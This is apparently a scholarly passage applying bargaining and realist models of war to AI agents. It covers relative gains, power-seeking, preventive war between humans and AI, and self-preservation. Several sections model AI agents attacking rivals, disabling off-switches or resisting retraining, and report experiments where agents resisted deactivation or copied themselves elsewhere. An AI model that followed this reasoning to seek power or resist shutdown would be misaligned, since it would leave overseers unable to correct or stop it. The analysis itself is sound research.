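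The proportional case is less safe in Fearon's model than in the illustration. In the model, B cannot profit by starting a war, but it can seize a little territory and leave A to decide whether to start one. Let c₂ be A's cost of fighting, measured in units of one period's use of all the territory, and let δ be the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 on a payoff one period later. A saves (1 − δ)c₂ by putting off a war for one period and loses z/(1 − δ) by giving up a slice of size z for good. The largest slice that A will surrender without fighting is therefore z = c₂(1 − δ)².

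If c₂ = 1 and δ = 0.9, B can take 1% of the territory each period, so if A starts with half, it loses everything after 50 periods. With δ = 0.99, B can take only 0.01% each period, and A loses everything after 5,000. At every step A does exactly as well by giving way as by fighting, so giving way is not a mistake. A's safety therefore depends both on whether B would profit from an all-out attack and on whether B can present A with a fait accompli.

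Surprise attacks create another problem, which Fearon treats separately from the effect of resources. Suppose the odds are proportional to resources, but the attacker fights as though it had 1.5 times what it holds. If each agent has 10 units, whoever attacks wins 60% of the time. At c = 0.1, the attacker would get 10.8 units on average, more than the 10 it already has, so each agent has reason to strike first even though neither is ahead. Dividing the deal's gains equally would not help, because each agent would then have 17 units but could expect 18.4 from attacking. When the advantage of striking first is this large, the agents' problem is no longer about relative gains.

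### Which gains convert for artificial agents

An AI agent could attack a rival without weapons, by taking over its accounts, deleting its copies or persuading the owner of a data centre to cut off its power. Some of these methods leave most of the prize intact. Processors keep running after someone steals the password to them, whereas bombing a factory destroys what the attacker hoped to gain. The share c that a fight destroys might therefore be low. Outside punishment can still deter an attack. At c = 0.1, B gains 2.8 units by attacking, so if the owner of the machines reliably took 3 units from any attacker, B would not attack A.

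Computing time is easy to convert into force because an agent can use it for almost anything. Restricting how B uses the computing time it gains from the data swap protects A only if B would not otherwise have done the permitted work, or if someone also monitors the rest of B's computing. For example, the two companies might agree that B may use the 10,000 hours it gains only for a particular training run. If B had already set aside 10,000 hours of its own for that run, it could then use those hours for something else.

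An agent can also turn extra copies of itself into force, since they let it try many lines of attack at once. Copies need processors to run on, so counting both the copies and the computing time they use may count one advantage twice. Copies are a separate advantage when B stores them where A can't reach them, because B would then survive losing a fight and so risks less by attacking.

Access can change the odds abruptly. Suppose A gives B an administrator's password so that they can work on a shared project. B may have gained no computing time, but it can now shut A down. Fearon finds that war can occur in this kind of situation. In his example, two states face each other across a mountain range or a river, and a state that gains a foothold on the far side immediately becomes much stronger. The weaker state may then prefer war to any concession that includes the foothold, because its rival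 cannot credibly promise not to demand more afterwards. Access is less dangerous if A can limit it to one task and withdraw it at any time, as long as B can't use it to prevent the withdrawal.

A deal with equal gains can still be dangerous if it reveals one side's weaknesses to the other. Suppose that A and B, with 10 units each, carry out a joint security audit that saves each of them 5. If B learns enough about A's systems to win a fight 80% of the time, then at c = 0.1 B expects 21.6 units if it attacks and 15 if it doesn't. A should refuse the deal, because it expects to end up with 5.4 units if it signs, less than the 10 it already has.

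Some gains can hardly be turned into force at all. If B's goal is to restore forests and it receives its 10 units as newly planted trees, they advance its goal without helping it fight. If A receives 4 units of computing time, it becomes the stronger of the two even though B gained more. At c = 0.1, A would win 73% of the time and would have reason to attack B for B's computing resources, even if A had no use for the trees. A gain that helps both agents defend themselves, such as a repair to software they share, may make an attack less attractive to either. An agent with an instrumental concern therefore cares about how a deal changes each side's ability to take and to defend, and the difference between their payoffs is only a rough guide to that.

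### When refusing does not help

Refusing the deal protects A only if it keeps B from getting the gains. Suppose a third agent, C, is willing to sign on the same terms. If A refuses, B signs with C and has 20 units, while A still has 10. At c = 0.1, B would then win a fight with A 89% of the time and would attack. A could expect to keep only 3 units, compared with 7.8 if it had signed. So the threat of conversion no longer gives A a reason to refuse, although A remains in serious danger. This calculation assumes that C stays out of the fight, and A would be safer if C came to its aid.

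Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, argues that gaps in economic gains between states are less dangerous when there are several major powers, partly because alliances shift and a state is unlikely to make itself safer by cutting back trade. The countries that threaten one another most also tend to have little to gain, in relative terms, from trading with one another, and an economic conflict can make a threat worse. Liberman therefore concludes that worries about security would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War.

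The argument holds only if other partners can supply what A withholds. Two AI agents may have no such partners if they hold the only copies of complementary data, or if one controls most of the available processors. Liberman's point about threats that grow out of economic conflict applies more widely. If A's refusal persuades B that A is preparing to attack, B may strike first even though it has gained nothing from trade.

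### When an AI system's power grows quickly

AI systems may also grow stronger without a deal. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a bargaining model of war to AI systems with roughly human-level abilities and goals that conflict with humanity's. In the model, two sides dispute a pot of resources. If they fight, a share d is destroyed and the winner takes the rest. If each has an even chance of winning and d = 0.2, each expects 0.4 of the pot from war, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 0.4. As long as the sides agree on the odds and can trust each other to keep a bargain, they have no reason to fight.

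Goldstein expects both conditions to fail. People and AI systems may disagree about the odds because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before. Even if they agreed, a rapid change in power could make a bargain worthless. Suppose there are two rounds, each with a pot of 1. War destroys 20% of each pot, and a war in the first round settles both rounds. Humans would win a first-round war 90% of the time, so they expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 per round from fighting immediately, or 1.44 in total.

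If the humans wait and the AI system's chance of winning rises from 10% to 90%, the system can expect 0.72 from war in the second round and won't settle for less, which leaves the humans with at most 0.28. Even if the system gave them the entire pot in the first round, they would get only 1.28 in total, so they do better by attacking at once. The system might promise to ask for less later, but nothing would force it to keep that promise. If its chance rose only to 60%, the humans could still get up to 0.52 in the second round, and a generous share in the first would be enough to prevent war. In this example, a bargain becomes impossible once the system's later chance of winning exceeds 70%.

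A war that a declining power starts for this reason is a preventive war. Some scholars explain Germany's part in starting the First World War by its fear of Russia's growing strength. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Goldstein draws on the political scientist Jack Levy, who weighs what the declining power would lose by waiting against what it would lose by fighting now. The loss from waiting grows with the expected change in power. A rising power that is satisfied with the existing arrangement may also have less reason to renegotiate it.

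Goldstein gives several reasons to expect a large shift in power towards AI systems. More data and computing power improve their performance predictably, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems can help build better ones. But the evidence for predictable improvement concerns a model's prediction error, and Goldstein points out that there is no obvious way to turn a test score into a chance of military victory. The case for preventive war depends on the size and speed of the shift, which are harder to defend than its direction.

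Sparta could not simply stop Athens from growing, but people build AI systems and supply their processors. They could slow the shift in power by training weaker systems or limiting the resources existing systems can use. Goldstein recommends limits on the growth of capabilities and on recursive self-improvement. As long as people can coordinate, this option weakens the comparison with earlier preventive wars. But if rival companies or governments each fear that the others will continue, they may all keep building these systems even though they would prefer joint restraint.

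Goldstein also argues that some bargains would themselves shift power. An AI system would become stronger if people let it improve itself and weaker if it accepted an off-switch. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a limited right to improve would shift power somewhat. But Fearon's 1996 result that small, smooth shifts need not cause war casts doubt on that conclusion. The two sides might agree on a slow rate of improvement if they could verify it. An off-switch is harder to divide, because a switch that stops the whole system shifts power all at once. Even a gradual arrangement could end badly for the weaker side, as in the case where B takes 1% of the territory each period.

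Two assumptions limit Goldstein's analysis. The first is that the sides have comparable power. Goldstein accepts that bargaining models do not apply to a system vastly stronger than humanity, so if AI systems passed through the human range quickly, the model might apply only briefly. The second is that there are something like two sides. Goldstein argues that AI systems could organize through companies, a government or a swarm of identical copies, and that they could fight a civil war without a state of their own. But people are also divided, and some would probably side with AI systems that served them. The contest might then involve many coalitions of people and AI systems, whose power need not shift in the same direction.

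One of Goldstein's remedies is more trade between people and AI systems, supported by property and contract rights, so that both sides would lose more in a war. But trade also gives each side resources it can use to fight. In the deal between A and B, neither would attack before the gains arrive, so trade creates the danger. Trade makes peace more secure if an attacker would lose more in future business than its new resources would help it seize. For B at c = 0.1, that future business would have to be worth more than 2.8 units.

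### Paying for defence in peacetime

The threat of war can waste resources even if nobody attacks. In Fearon's 2018 model, two states choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms deter the other state, help to take territory, and influence how the two settle other disputes. The states can agree to limit their arms, but only as far as the danger of war allows. Fearon attributes the waste to the way arming makes peace worth less. In the usual account of the security dilemma, by contrast, states arm because they are unsure of each other's intentions, even though they are content with what they have.

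Suppose two AI agents each receive 100 hours of computing time a day. An agent that eliminates its rival would receive 160 hours a day from then on and would no longer need to defend itself. With even odds of winning, each can expect an average of 80 hours a day from war, ignoring the period of fighting. If each spends 10 hours a day on defence and on readiness to strike, peace leaves it with 90, so neither attacks. But together they lose 20 hours a day to these preparations. Neither can safely stop preparing on its own, because a rival whose chance of winning rose to 60% could expect 96 hours a day from attacking, more than the 90 it keeps in peace.

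If new methods of attack forced each agent to spend 25 hours on protection, peace would be worth only 75 hours, and both would prefer to fight although their odds of winning were still equal. The feedback in Fearon's model arises because an agent that spends more on protection has less to lose by ending the peace, so its rival has more to fear and needs more protection too.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* extends Fearon's model to show how states fare as attacking becomes easier. When defenders have a large advantage, states can deter one another with few arms and keep most of what they produce. As the advantage moves towards attackers, states have to spend more on arms to preserve peace, until war becomes the only outcome. A further shift towards attackers can then leave states better off on average, because extra arms make less difference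 when striking first is more important, and because wars end sooner. States therefore do best when defenders have a large advantage and worst when the balance is somewhere between the two extremes.

Bressler and colleagues measure the improvement at the offensive end by a state's expected payoff before the war, when it could still win or lose. After the war, the winner no longer has to pay for defence because it has eliminated its rival, and the loser receives nothing. Their examples include the unification of Japan around 1600, after more than a century of civil war, and Qin Shi Huang's conquest of China in nine years. They note that states could end the costs of anarchy without a war by forming a federation.

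They also warn that governments have often overestimated how easy an attack would be. Austria-Hungary expected a quick victory over Serbia in 1914, as Iraq did over Iran in 1980, but both wars lasted for years. An AI agent that made the same mistake might attack when c was 0.3, and a rival that expected the mistake would have reason to refuse a deal that both could have carried out in peace.

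## The threat of elimination

Realists usually explain a state's worry about its rivals' gains by its wish to survive. The machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, applies the same reasoning to AI agents. An agent would have reason to seek power if five conditions held together:

1. It tries to preserve itself, because it can't pursue its other goals once it is gone.
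2. No authority protects it.
3. Others can harm it, for example by hacking into the machines it runs on.
4. It pursues long-term goals rationally.
5. It can't be sure what others intend.

Suppose all five conditions are true of A. B can destroy A and might want to, and nobody would stop B. A's goals lie in the future, so A could not achieve them if B destroyed it, and a rational agent prepares for that. A can build up its own strength or weaken B. A doesn't have to be hostile or enjoy power to do this. Hendrycks adds that the five conditions may not hold at all times.

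### Why safety might depend on the gap

The conditions give A a reason to want power, but not yet a reason to reject a deal that gives A 4 units and B 10. The deal would make both agents stronger. It endangers A only if A's safety depends on its strength relative to B's rather than on reaching a fixed level of defence.

In a race to find a security flaw, an agent's safety depends on how much it searches relative to its rival. Suppose A and B are both looking for the same undiscovered flaw in the server A runs on. If A finds it first, A repairs it, but if B does, B deletes A. Both search for 10,000 hours a month, so each has a 50% chance of finding it first. The data swap would give A 4,000 more hours and B 10,000 more. If both spend these extra hours on the search, A's chance of surviving falls from 50% to 41%, even though A is searching 40% more than before.

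A good password can make A's safety almost independent of the gap. Suppose the machine that stores A deletes files only for someone who enters a random 128-bit password. At a trillion guesses a second, B would need about 5 billion billion years on average to guess it. If the swap doubled B's speed, B would still need more than 2 billion billion years. A can accept the deal unless B could use its extra hours to find a flaw in the machine's software or bribe its owner.

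An agent's strength also depends on how effectively it uses its resources. Hendrycks calls this intelligence and offers a rough equation in which power is resources multiplied by intelligence. If A gets three times as much out of each unit as B does, A's 4 units add 12 to its power, while B's 10 units add 10.

### Objections to the five conditions

The case for self-preservation looks strong. In Hendrycks's example, a robot told to make coffee might disable its off-switch, because it can't make coffee while it is off. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a more general argument. A destroyed agent can only do nothing. A surviving agent can do that too, and it usually has other options, so survival should never leave it worse off, whatever it wants.

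Tarsney calls this an idealization, and it fails when shutting down has effects of its own. Hendrycks describes an AI system that guards a database on the server it runs on. If the system detects an intruder, its best option may be to shut down the server, and itself with it, because staying on and doing nothing would leave the intruder inside. This is especially so if it trusts its operators to restart it.

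Hendrycks also argues from evolution that self-preserving agents become more common over time because the others disappear. This argument doesn't depend on how any agent reasons. But as long as people decide which systems to copy, they may prefer systems that shut down when told to, which would make self-preservation rarer.

Some evidence suggests that current agents try to preserve themselves. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) cites experiments by the AI company Anthropic and the research groups Palisade Research and Apollo Research, and describes agents that resisted deactivation or tried to copy themselves to other machines. Chin attributes this behavior to systems pursuing goals when they have tools and understand their situation, rather than to a survival instinct. The experimenters used adversarial settings, so the results show that self-preservation can occur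 but not how often it would in ordinary use.

The claim that no authority protects them is harder to accept for AI agents in general, since most run on machines whose owners can call the police. Hendrycks lists four situations in which an agent might have no protection. It might operate outside the control of any company or government. It might work for criminals, who can't ask the police for help. A war, a pandemic or a competitor might destroy whoever protected it. Or it might help run a military or advise political leaders, and so face the same dangers as the state it serves.

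An owner's protection is also incomplete. The company that runs A will keep B off its servers, but it may delete A when a cheaper system comes along. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a legal arrangement that could protect agents better, though its main purpose is to hold them responsible for harm. AI agents would run human-owned "algorithmic corporations" that could hold property, make contracts and go to court. If B stole processors from A's corporation, the corporation could sue. But the law would not protect it from competition. Arbel and colleagues expect badly managed corporations to run out of money and computing power and "die". A rival rich enough to outbid A for every processor could legally eliminate it.

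Software that runs on a thousand machines at once can still be vulnerable. The copies all need processors, and they may share a flaw that lets one attack work on all of them.

Long-term goals are common but not universal. An agent sent to buy milk has no use for power that takes years to acquire. Hendrycks replies that developers often give AI agents long-term goals and try to make them rational. Even then, agents may respond differently to the same danger. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the same structural conditions led to very different outcomes depending on which language models were playing. A structural realist could answer that anarchy eliminates those who ignore its dangers, but too slowly for this to happen in a short game. This defense makes the theory less useful for predicting whether a particular agent will sign a particular deal.

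Uncertainty about intentions may be easier to reduce for AI agents than for states. Hendrycks suggests that agents could check one another's intentions using transparency research, which studies how AI systems work internally. Such a check would be reliable only until someone retrained the system or gave it new instructions. Being certain of another agent's intentions doesn't always help, either. When a fight would have destroyed only 10% of the two agents' resources, A refused the deal because it knew exactly what B would do. In that case A needs B to be unable to attack, or to lose by attacking. Hendrycks hopes that research on controlling AI systems could let agents make credible commitments of this kind.

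### The costs of seeking power

Even if all five conditions hold, seeking power may be a poor way to survive. Hendrycks points out that power is useful almost by definition, since the word means the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, but that doesn't make it worth seeking. For example, someone who hates traffic could become president and travel with a motorcade that clears the roads, but would do better to avoid driving at rush hour.

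Power-seeking can also provoke retaliation. Countries that threaten to invade their neighbours often face sanctions, and a community of AI agents might likewise combine against any member that sought too much power. Greater intelligence would not necessarily protect an agent from retaliation, because the others would be getting more intelligent too. Suppose four agents hold 10 units of power each, and one of them, A, doubles its holding to 20. A is now twice as strong as any other agent, but the other three have 30 units between them. If they would have left A alone at 10 but combine against it at 20, A has made itself less safe by getting ahead.

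These drawbacks weigh more against seizing a lead than against denying one to a rival. A can immediately refuse the deal that gives it 4 units and B 10, and it loses only its 4 units unless B sees the refusal as a threat.

### Thorstad's critique

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate when arguing about AI and power. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents are likely to pursue it. The strongest is that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Similarly, A might sign even if B's gain would make A less safe, because A wants its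 own share or cares about what B will do with the rest.

Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that agents will tend to seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. In a simplified case, an agent can end up in any one of four states, one of which is being shut down, and each state has a different value to the agent. There are 24 ways to assign the values to the states. Shutdown has the highest value in 6 of them, so "most" goals favour avoiding shutdown. The theorem extends this to agents that move through many states over time, and shows that positions with more options tend to be better in the same sense.

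Thorstad objects that the result depends on how one counts the states. Thorstad replaces shutdown with a "Dreamland" of 100 harmless states, which the agent can never leave and where it does things like count sheep. The same method then implies that about 97% of assignments favour entering Dreamland. If that prediction is sound, designers can make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland. If it is unsound, because an agent would see little difference between different ways of counting sheep, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will want.

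Thorstad also questions how much we can learn about real agents by reassigning their values. A person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her would become a robber if the values they place on the two acts were swapped. It doesn't follow that this person came close to becoming a robber, because upbringing doesn't assign values at random. The training of an AI agent doesn't either. Finally, avoiding shutdown is very different from seeking control over humanity.

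Thorstad is less convincing on how current models would behave. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked if it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research, the model said no and gave sensible reasons. But the experiments that Chin cites suggest that a good answer in conversation is weak evidence of what a system will do when it has tools and a task to finish.

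A relative-gains concern also requires much less than Thorstad's strongest claim, since an agent can turn down a data swap to protect its servers without trying to rule anyone. The agent does need a reason to think that B's power comes at its own expense, and Tarsney points out that this isn't always true of power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings, but are so deferential that any one of them could have had a different pizza just by asking. Each has complete power over the order, and nobody has less power as a result. Power comes at least partly at others' expense when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney also expects the usefulness of power to predict less about agents in a world of many competitors than about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power.

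### What an AI agent can lose

An agent is eliminated when it can no longer advance its goals, whether because it was deleted, was replaced or permanently lost its resources. An agent with copies or successors may not be eliminated when it loses one running process, and may not even regard this as a loss.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested how much this depends on what a model takes itself to be. They trained versions of five language models to use "I" for different things, such as their weights (the numbers that training sets) or a single running process. The training dialogues explained what would end each kind of self but expressed no wish to survive. Hao and Ho then asked the models to approve or reject a plan to shut them down, delete their weights and give their work to a substitute. The table shows how often they approved:

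| What "I" refers to | Identical substitute | Unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 47% | 58% |
| The model's weights | 74% | 18% |
| Its family of related models | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% |
| This running process | 11% | 5% |

Models that identified with their weights usually accepted shutdown if the same weights would keep running elsewhere, while models that identified with one process rarely accepted it at all. These choices were all hypothetical, so they show that a self-description can change a model's stated preferences, but not what an agent would do if a rival attacked it.

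Backups can make a rival's gain much less threatening. Suppose A exists in four places and B has a 10% chance of destroying each copy. If the chances are independent, B has a 0.01% chance of destroying all four. A deal that doubled B's chance against each copy would raise this to only 0.16%. But if one flaw exposes all four copies, the backups don't help, and the deal raises B's chance of destroying them all from 10% to 20%.

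To protect an agent, a backup also has to be recent, and the agent needs somewhere to run it. *Eigenism* (2026) treats the identity of AI systems as a matter of degree, so little is lost when a copy is deleted just after it splits from the original, because the two have had little time to diverge. If A's latest backup is a year old, B can still destroy a year of A's work. And if B controls all the processors, A's files may survive indefinitely without advancing A's goals. An agent with good backups therefore has less to fear from a rival that gets better at deleting files than from one that gains control over where software can run.

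An agent may lose nothing by being deleted if its successor shares its goals. Suppose A could complete 60 experiments with its processors and a planned successor could complete 90. If A cares only about how many experiments get done, it should welcome the replacement. Tarsney's argument for survival doesn't apply here, because if A survived and did nothing, it would keep the processors from a better researcher. B's gain threatens A's goal only if B could also stop the successor. But if A wanted to do the experiments itself, it would lose all 60 by being replaced, however many the successor completed.

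For an agent, being replaced by a version with different goals can be worse than being deleted. Suppose A wants to restore forests, and B persuades A's owner to retrain it to clear land for farming. The new version will use A's processors and passwords against the forests. *Eigenism* describes an upgrade that completely overwrites a system's character as destruction followed by replacement, although smaller changes need not end the system's identity. If the new version merely preferred oaks to pines, A would lose little. When B persuades the owner to retrain A, the threat is B's influence over the owner, which B could gain without becoming any better at fighting. A's passwords would be no protection, because its owner already has them.

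Finally, an agent may not value its own survival. If it only has to translate one document, B's gain matters to it only if B can interfere before it finishes. But the agent may value other things that B could harm. If it wants fewer people to die of malaria, it will care whether B can seize the clinics' budget, even if it doesn't expect to be running by then. An AI system that advises a government may be willing to shut down and still oppose a deal that puts a hostile state ahead, because the government wants to survive. Removing an agent's wish to survive therefore removes its instrumental concern with relative gains only if its rival can't harm anything else it values.

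### Enough power, or as much as possible

An agent whose safety depends on its strength relative to others still has to decide how much strength to seek. Hendrycks describes how structural realists disagree on this question. Defensive realists, such as Waltz, think a state should seek enough power to be safe and that trying for the maximum invites punishment. Offensive realists, such as Mearsheimer, think a state should gain as much power as possible and can sometimes benefit from pursuing hegemony, or dominance over other states.

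Suppose that A and B hold 10 units each, and that A is safe as long as it has at least 40% of the total. The deal that gives A 4 units and B 10 would reduce A's share from 50% to 41%. A defensive realist would advise A to sign, because it would gain 4 units and still be safe. An offensive realist would advise A to refuse, because they would want it to keep its share as high as possible. If A signed, a second identical deal would reduce its share to 37.5%, so both would advise A to refuse it.

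*What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?* (Slenzok, 2025) argues that Mearsheimer's conclusion doesn't follow from his assumptions. Those assumptions are close to the five conditions that Hendrycks lists, and several critics have noted that they add nothing to Waltz's. Something else must therefore explain why Mearsheimer's states try to dominate while Waltz's are content with a balance of power.

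Slenzok answers in part that Mearsheimer confuses having hegemony with trying to get it. Hegemony might make a state safe, but four of the five bids Mearsheimer discusses failed (one by Napoleonic France, two by Germany and one by Japan). Only the United States succeeded, and its neighbours were exceptionally weak. If hegemony is worth 100 to a state, the existing balance 70 and defeat 0, a bid makes sense only when its chance of success is above 70%.

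Uncertainty doesn't justify assuming the worst. Canadians can't be certain that the United States won't invade, but they have good reason to think it won't any time soon. Slenzok concludes that Mearsheimer's theory depends on the unstated assumption that states value security absolutely. In practice, security competes with other goods, and a little more of it is worth less to a state that is already fairly safe. Suppose a deal would take A from 10 units to 14 but lower its chance of surviving from 96% to 95%. If A gets nothing when it doesn't survive, accepting is worth 13.3 units on average and refusing is worth 9.6. Only an agent that put survival far above everything else would refuse.

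This criticism is stronger for states than for AI agents. Governments have many aims and must satisfy many domestic interests. Mearsheimer also expects great powers to settle for dominating their own regions, because projecting military power across oceans is hard. Training might leave an AI agent with an overriding wish to keep running, and the agent could act over networks that span the world. But that wish would come from its training, and anarchy alone would not make an agent give up 4 units for one more percentage point of safety.

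## Which goals make relative power matter

B attacked A after an unequal deal because it wanted as many units as possible. With a different goal, it might have left A alone, even with the same resources and odds. Suppose again that A holds 14 units after the deal and B holds 20, that a fight would destroy 10% of everything, and that B would win 74% of the time. The table shows what B can expect from peace and from an attack under six goals.

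| B's goal | If B leaves A alone | If B attacks | Does B attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have at least 5 units | 100% chance of success | 74% chance of success | No |
| Have as many units as possible | 20 units | 22.8 units on average | Yes |
| Have more units, but with diminishing returns (value is the square root of units held) | Value of 4.47 | Value of 4.12 on average | No |
| Have more units than A | 100% chance of success | 74% chance of success | No |
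| Achieve the same thing A wants, whoever does the work | 34 units in total | 30.6 units in total | No |
| Undo whatever A achieves | 6 units more than A | 15 units more than A on average | Yes |

These calculations assume that B has only one goal. Even a B that wanted as many units as possible might refuse to steal, for the reasons Thorstad gives for not robbing a bank. Whether A should fear B also depends on what A wants, because some agents have more to lose from an attack than others.

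### Satiable goals

A satiable goal is one that a limited amount of resources can fully meet. If agent B needs only 5 units to finish translating an archive, it would risk those units by attacking agent A and gain nothing by winning. A can therefore accept a deal that gives B far more than A gets.

But A has to know what B wants. If A wants as many units as possible, it makes the same calculation as when it was unsure of the cost of fighting, and signs if it thinks the chance of an attack is below about 65%. B can't resolve A's uncertainty by saying it needs only 5 units, because B would have reason to say so even if it wanted everything.

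A satiable agent still has reason to fear an insatiable rival. Suppose A needs only 5 units and B wants as many as possible. Without the deal, each holds 10, B has no reason to attack, and A is certain to succeed. With the deal, B attacks, and A's chance of success falls to 26%. The 4 units A gains don't make up for this, because it already had enough. So a satiable A should refuse even if it sees only a 1% chance that B will attack, whereas an A that wanted as many units as possible would accept a 50% chance.

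Fear can also lead a satiable agent into a preventive war. If B needs only 5 units for its task but expects A to grow until A has an even chance of destroying it, B may prefer to fight now, while its own chance of winning is 74%. B might also keep gathering resources after it has the 5 units, possibly without limit, if each extra unit makes the first 5 a little safer.

Satiable agents are also dangerous when they don't have enough. If B needs 30 units to build a telescope and has no other way to get them, its 20 units are useless. Winning a fight would leave it with 30.6, so B would attack even if its chance of winning were only 10%. A deal can remove this motive. If A needs 12 units and holds 10, it has reason to attack B for an even chance at 18. The deal leaves A with 14, so it no longer has anything to gain by fighting.

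### Agents that always want more

An agent that values every unit equally has reason both to attack and to fear attack. If a fight destroys 10% of everything, B attacks whenever its chance of winning is above 65%, because it risks its 20 units to end up with 30.6.

Many agents would benefit from more resources but get less out of each additional unit. For example, a research agent might spend its first units on its most promising experiments and later units on less promising ones. If B values its holdings at their square root, it attacks only if its chance of winning is above 81%.

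Diminishing returns have the opposite effect on an agent's fear of attack. If A values its holdings by their square root, refusing the deal is worth 3.16 to it. Signing is worth 3.74 if B leaves it alone, but only 1.41 if B attacks. A therefore signs only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 25%, compared with 65% if it valued every unit equally. An agent that is less likely to start a fight can be more likely to refuse a profitable deal. Two cautious agents could cooperate easily if each knew the other was cautious, but a cautious agent facing a stranger might not sign.

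Diminishing returns don't always rule out an attack, either. A square root keeps rising without limit, so a large enough prize can still tempt B. An even chance at 100 units would be worth 5 to it, more than the 4.47 it gets from keeping its 20. An upper limit on the value B places on resources would be safer.

### Goals defined by rank

If B's goal is to have more units than A, B succeeds after the deal and would risk its lead by fighting. But if A also wants to be ahead, it is certain to fail if it keeps the peace and has a 26% chance of success if it attacks. The agent that is behind therefore has reason to attack, and the leader has reason to fear an attack.

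The losses from fighting don't deter A. Even if a fight destroyed 90% of all units, the winner would hold the remaining 3.4 and the loser none, so A would still have a 26% chance of coming first. An agent that wanted as many units as possible would never start such a fight.

A would refuse the deal if it regarded the original tie as better than second place. If A regarded a tie as a failure, it would have reason to attack even without the deal. The parties also can't share first place by dividing the gains differently. Rank-based goals are less dangerous when there is more than one place to aim for. If A wants to be the best translator and B wants to be the best weather forecaster, both can succeed. Ten agents that each want to rank in the top ten of a hundred can also all succeed, although they may still fight over processors.

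### Compatible and opposed goals

If A and B both want to restore the same forests, and each knows this, neither has reason to attack or fear the other. A deal that gives A 4 units and B 10 adds 14 units to their joint effort. A might even prefer B to hold all the units if B plants trees more efficiently.

Shared goals offer less protection if the agents don't trust each other's judgement. If A thinks B will plant trees that die in the first drought, A may want control over B's units even though they share a goal. And if A wrongly believes that B wants to clear the forests, A may refuse the deal or attack. Agents may also need the same resources even when both could achieve their goals. An agent that forecasts the weather has no objection to another agent cataloguing stars, but it may object to losing its processors.

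Opposed goals make the gap matter even if nobody can attack. Suppose A uses each unit it gets to plant a hectare of forest, and B uses each of its units to clear one. A deal that gives A 4 units and B 10 would then shrink the forest by 6 hectares, so A should refuse it even if someone could guarantee A's safety. A behaves like an agent that cares only about the gap, but it would stop objecting if B used its units for something other than clearing forest.

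B also has a much stronger motive to attack when its goal is opposed to A's, because winning stops A's planting and gives B more units for clearing. In the table, attacking increases B's average lead from 6 units to 15. B would have reason to attack unless a fight destroyed more than about 64% of everything. If B only wanted as many units as possible, that threshold would be 21%.

### Measuring power among several agents

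These examples depend on knowing what each agent wants. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, proposes a way to measure power when an agent might have any of a range of goals. The work extends a single-agent measure by Alexander Turner, who supervised the project. An agent's POWER, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, is found in three steps:

1. Hold the other agents' strategies fixed.
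2. For each goal the agent might have, find the highest expected reward it could get by choosing its own actions.
3. Average these rewards over the possible goals.

Stavrianos gives the example of a team project. You might want it finished quickly, or want it to include a feature of your own. Your POWER is highest if your teammates do whatever you ask and lowest if they sabotage you. It is usually somewhere in between, because they have their own ideas about the project.

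Stavrianos and Turner prove that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the players' POWERs add up to at least that total. They add up to exactly that total if and only if the players are in equilibrium, meaning that no player, whatever its goal, could do better by changing only its own strategy.

The proof starts from the fact that a player's best response can't earn less than its current strategy, so its POWER is at least its current expected reward. The players' current expected rewards add up to the game's constant, so their POWERs must add up to at least that constant. If the POWERs add up to more, some player could earn more by changing its strategy.

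Suppose B attacks one of two servers and A guards one. A scores 1 if it guards the right server, and otherwise B scores 1, so the constant sum of their scores is 1. If B always attacks the first server and A always guards it, A's POWER is 1. B's POWER is also 1, because it could switch to the unguarded server, so the total is 2. If both choose a server at random, each has a 50% chance of scoring no matter which server it picks, so each has a POWER of 0.5 and the total is 1.

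Stavrianos infers that power becomes scarcer as agents get better at pursuing their goals. A player's own POWER doesn't depend on how well it plays, but playing better tends to reduce what its opponents could gain from its mistakes. A commenter on the original post found this obvious, since not everyone can win a constant-sum game. Turner replied that he had at first wrongly expected total power to be constant however the players behaved. He added that the proof uses a notion of power that matches the earlier single-agent results.

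Constant-sum games have no joint gains or losses, so the assumption leaves out most of what matters for cooperation. The deal between A and B, for example, creates 14 units, and a fight after it would destroy 3.4. The theorem also doesn't apply to two satiable agents that could both succeed. Stavrianos suspects, but doesn't prove, that players' POWERs add up to the highest possible total when all players have identical goals, and that other games fall between this case and the constant-sum case. The theorem covers a single round in which everyone moves at once, so it doesn't show how an advantage grows over time.

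### Gridworld experiments with unrelated goals

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied two agents whose goals were neither identical nor opposed. One agent represented a human and the other a powerful AI system, and both moved around a computer-generated maze with 31 open squares. The experimenters gave them many pairs of goals, each made up of random rewards for different combinations of the two agents' positions. They drew the two agents' rewards independently, so one agent's goal gave no information about the other's.

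They trained the human agent first and froze its behaviour, then trained the AI agent to do as well as possible against it. They chose this order because they assumed that a powerful AI system would learn much faster than people do. For every arrangement, they calculated each agent's expected reward, averaged over the possible goals. The human agent's figure was based on its frozen strategies, so it could be lower than the best the agent could achieve.

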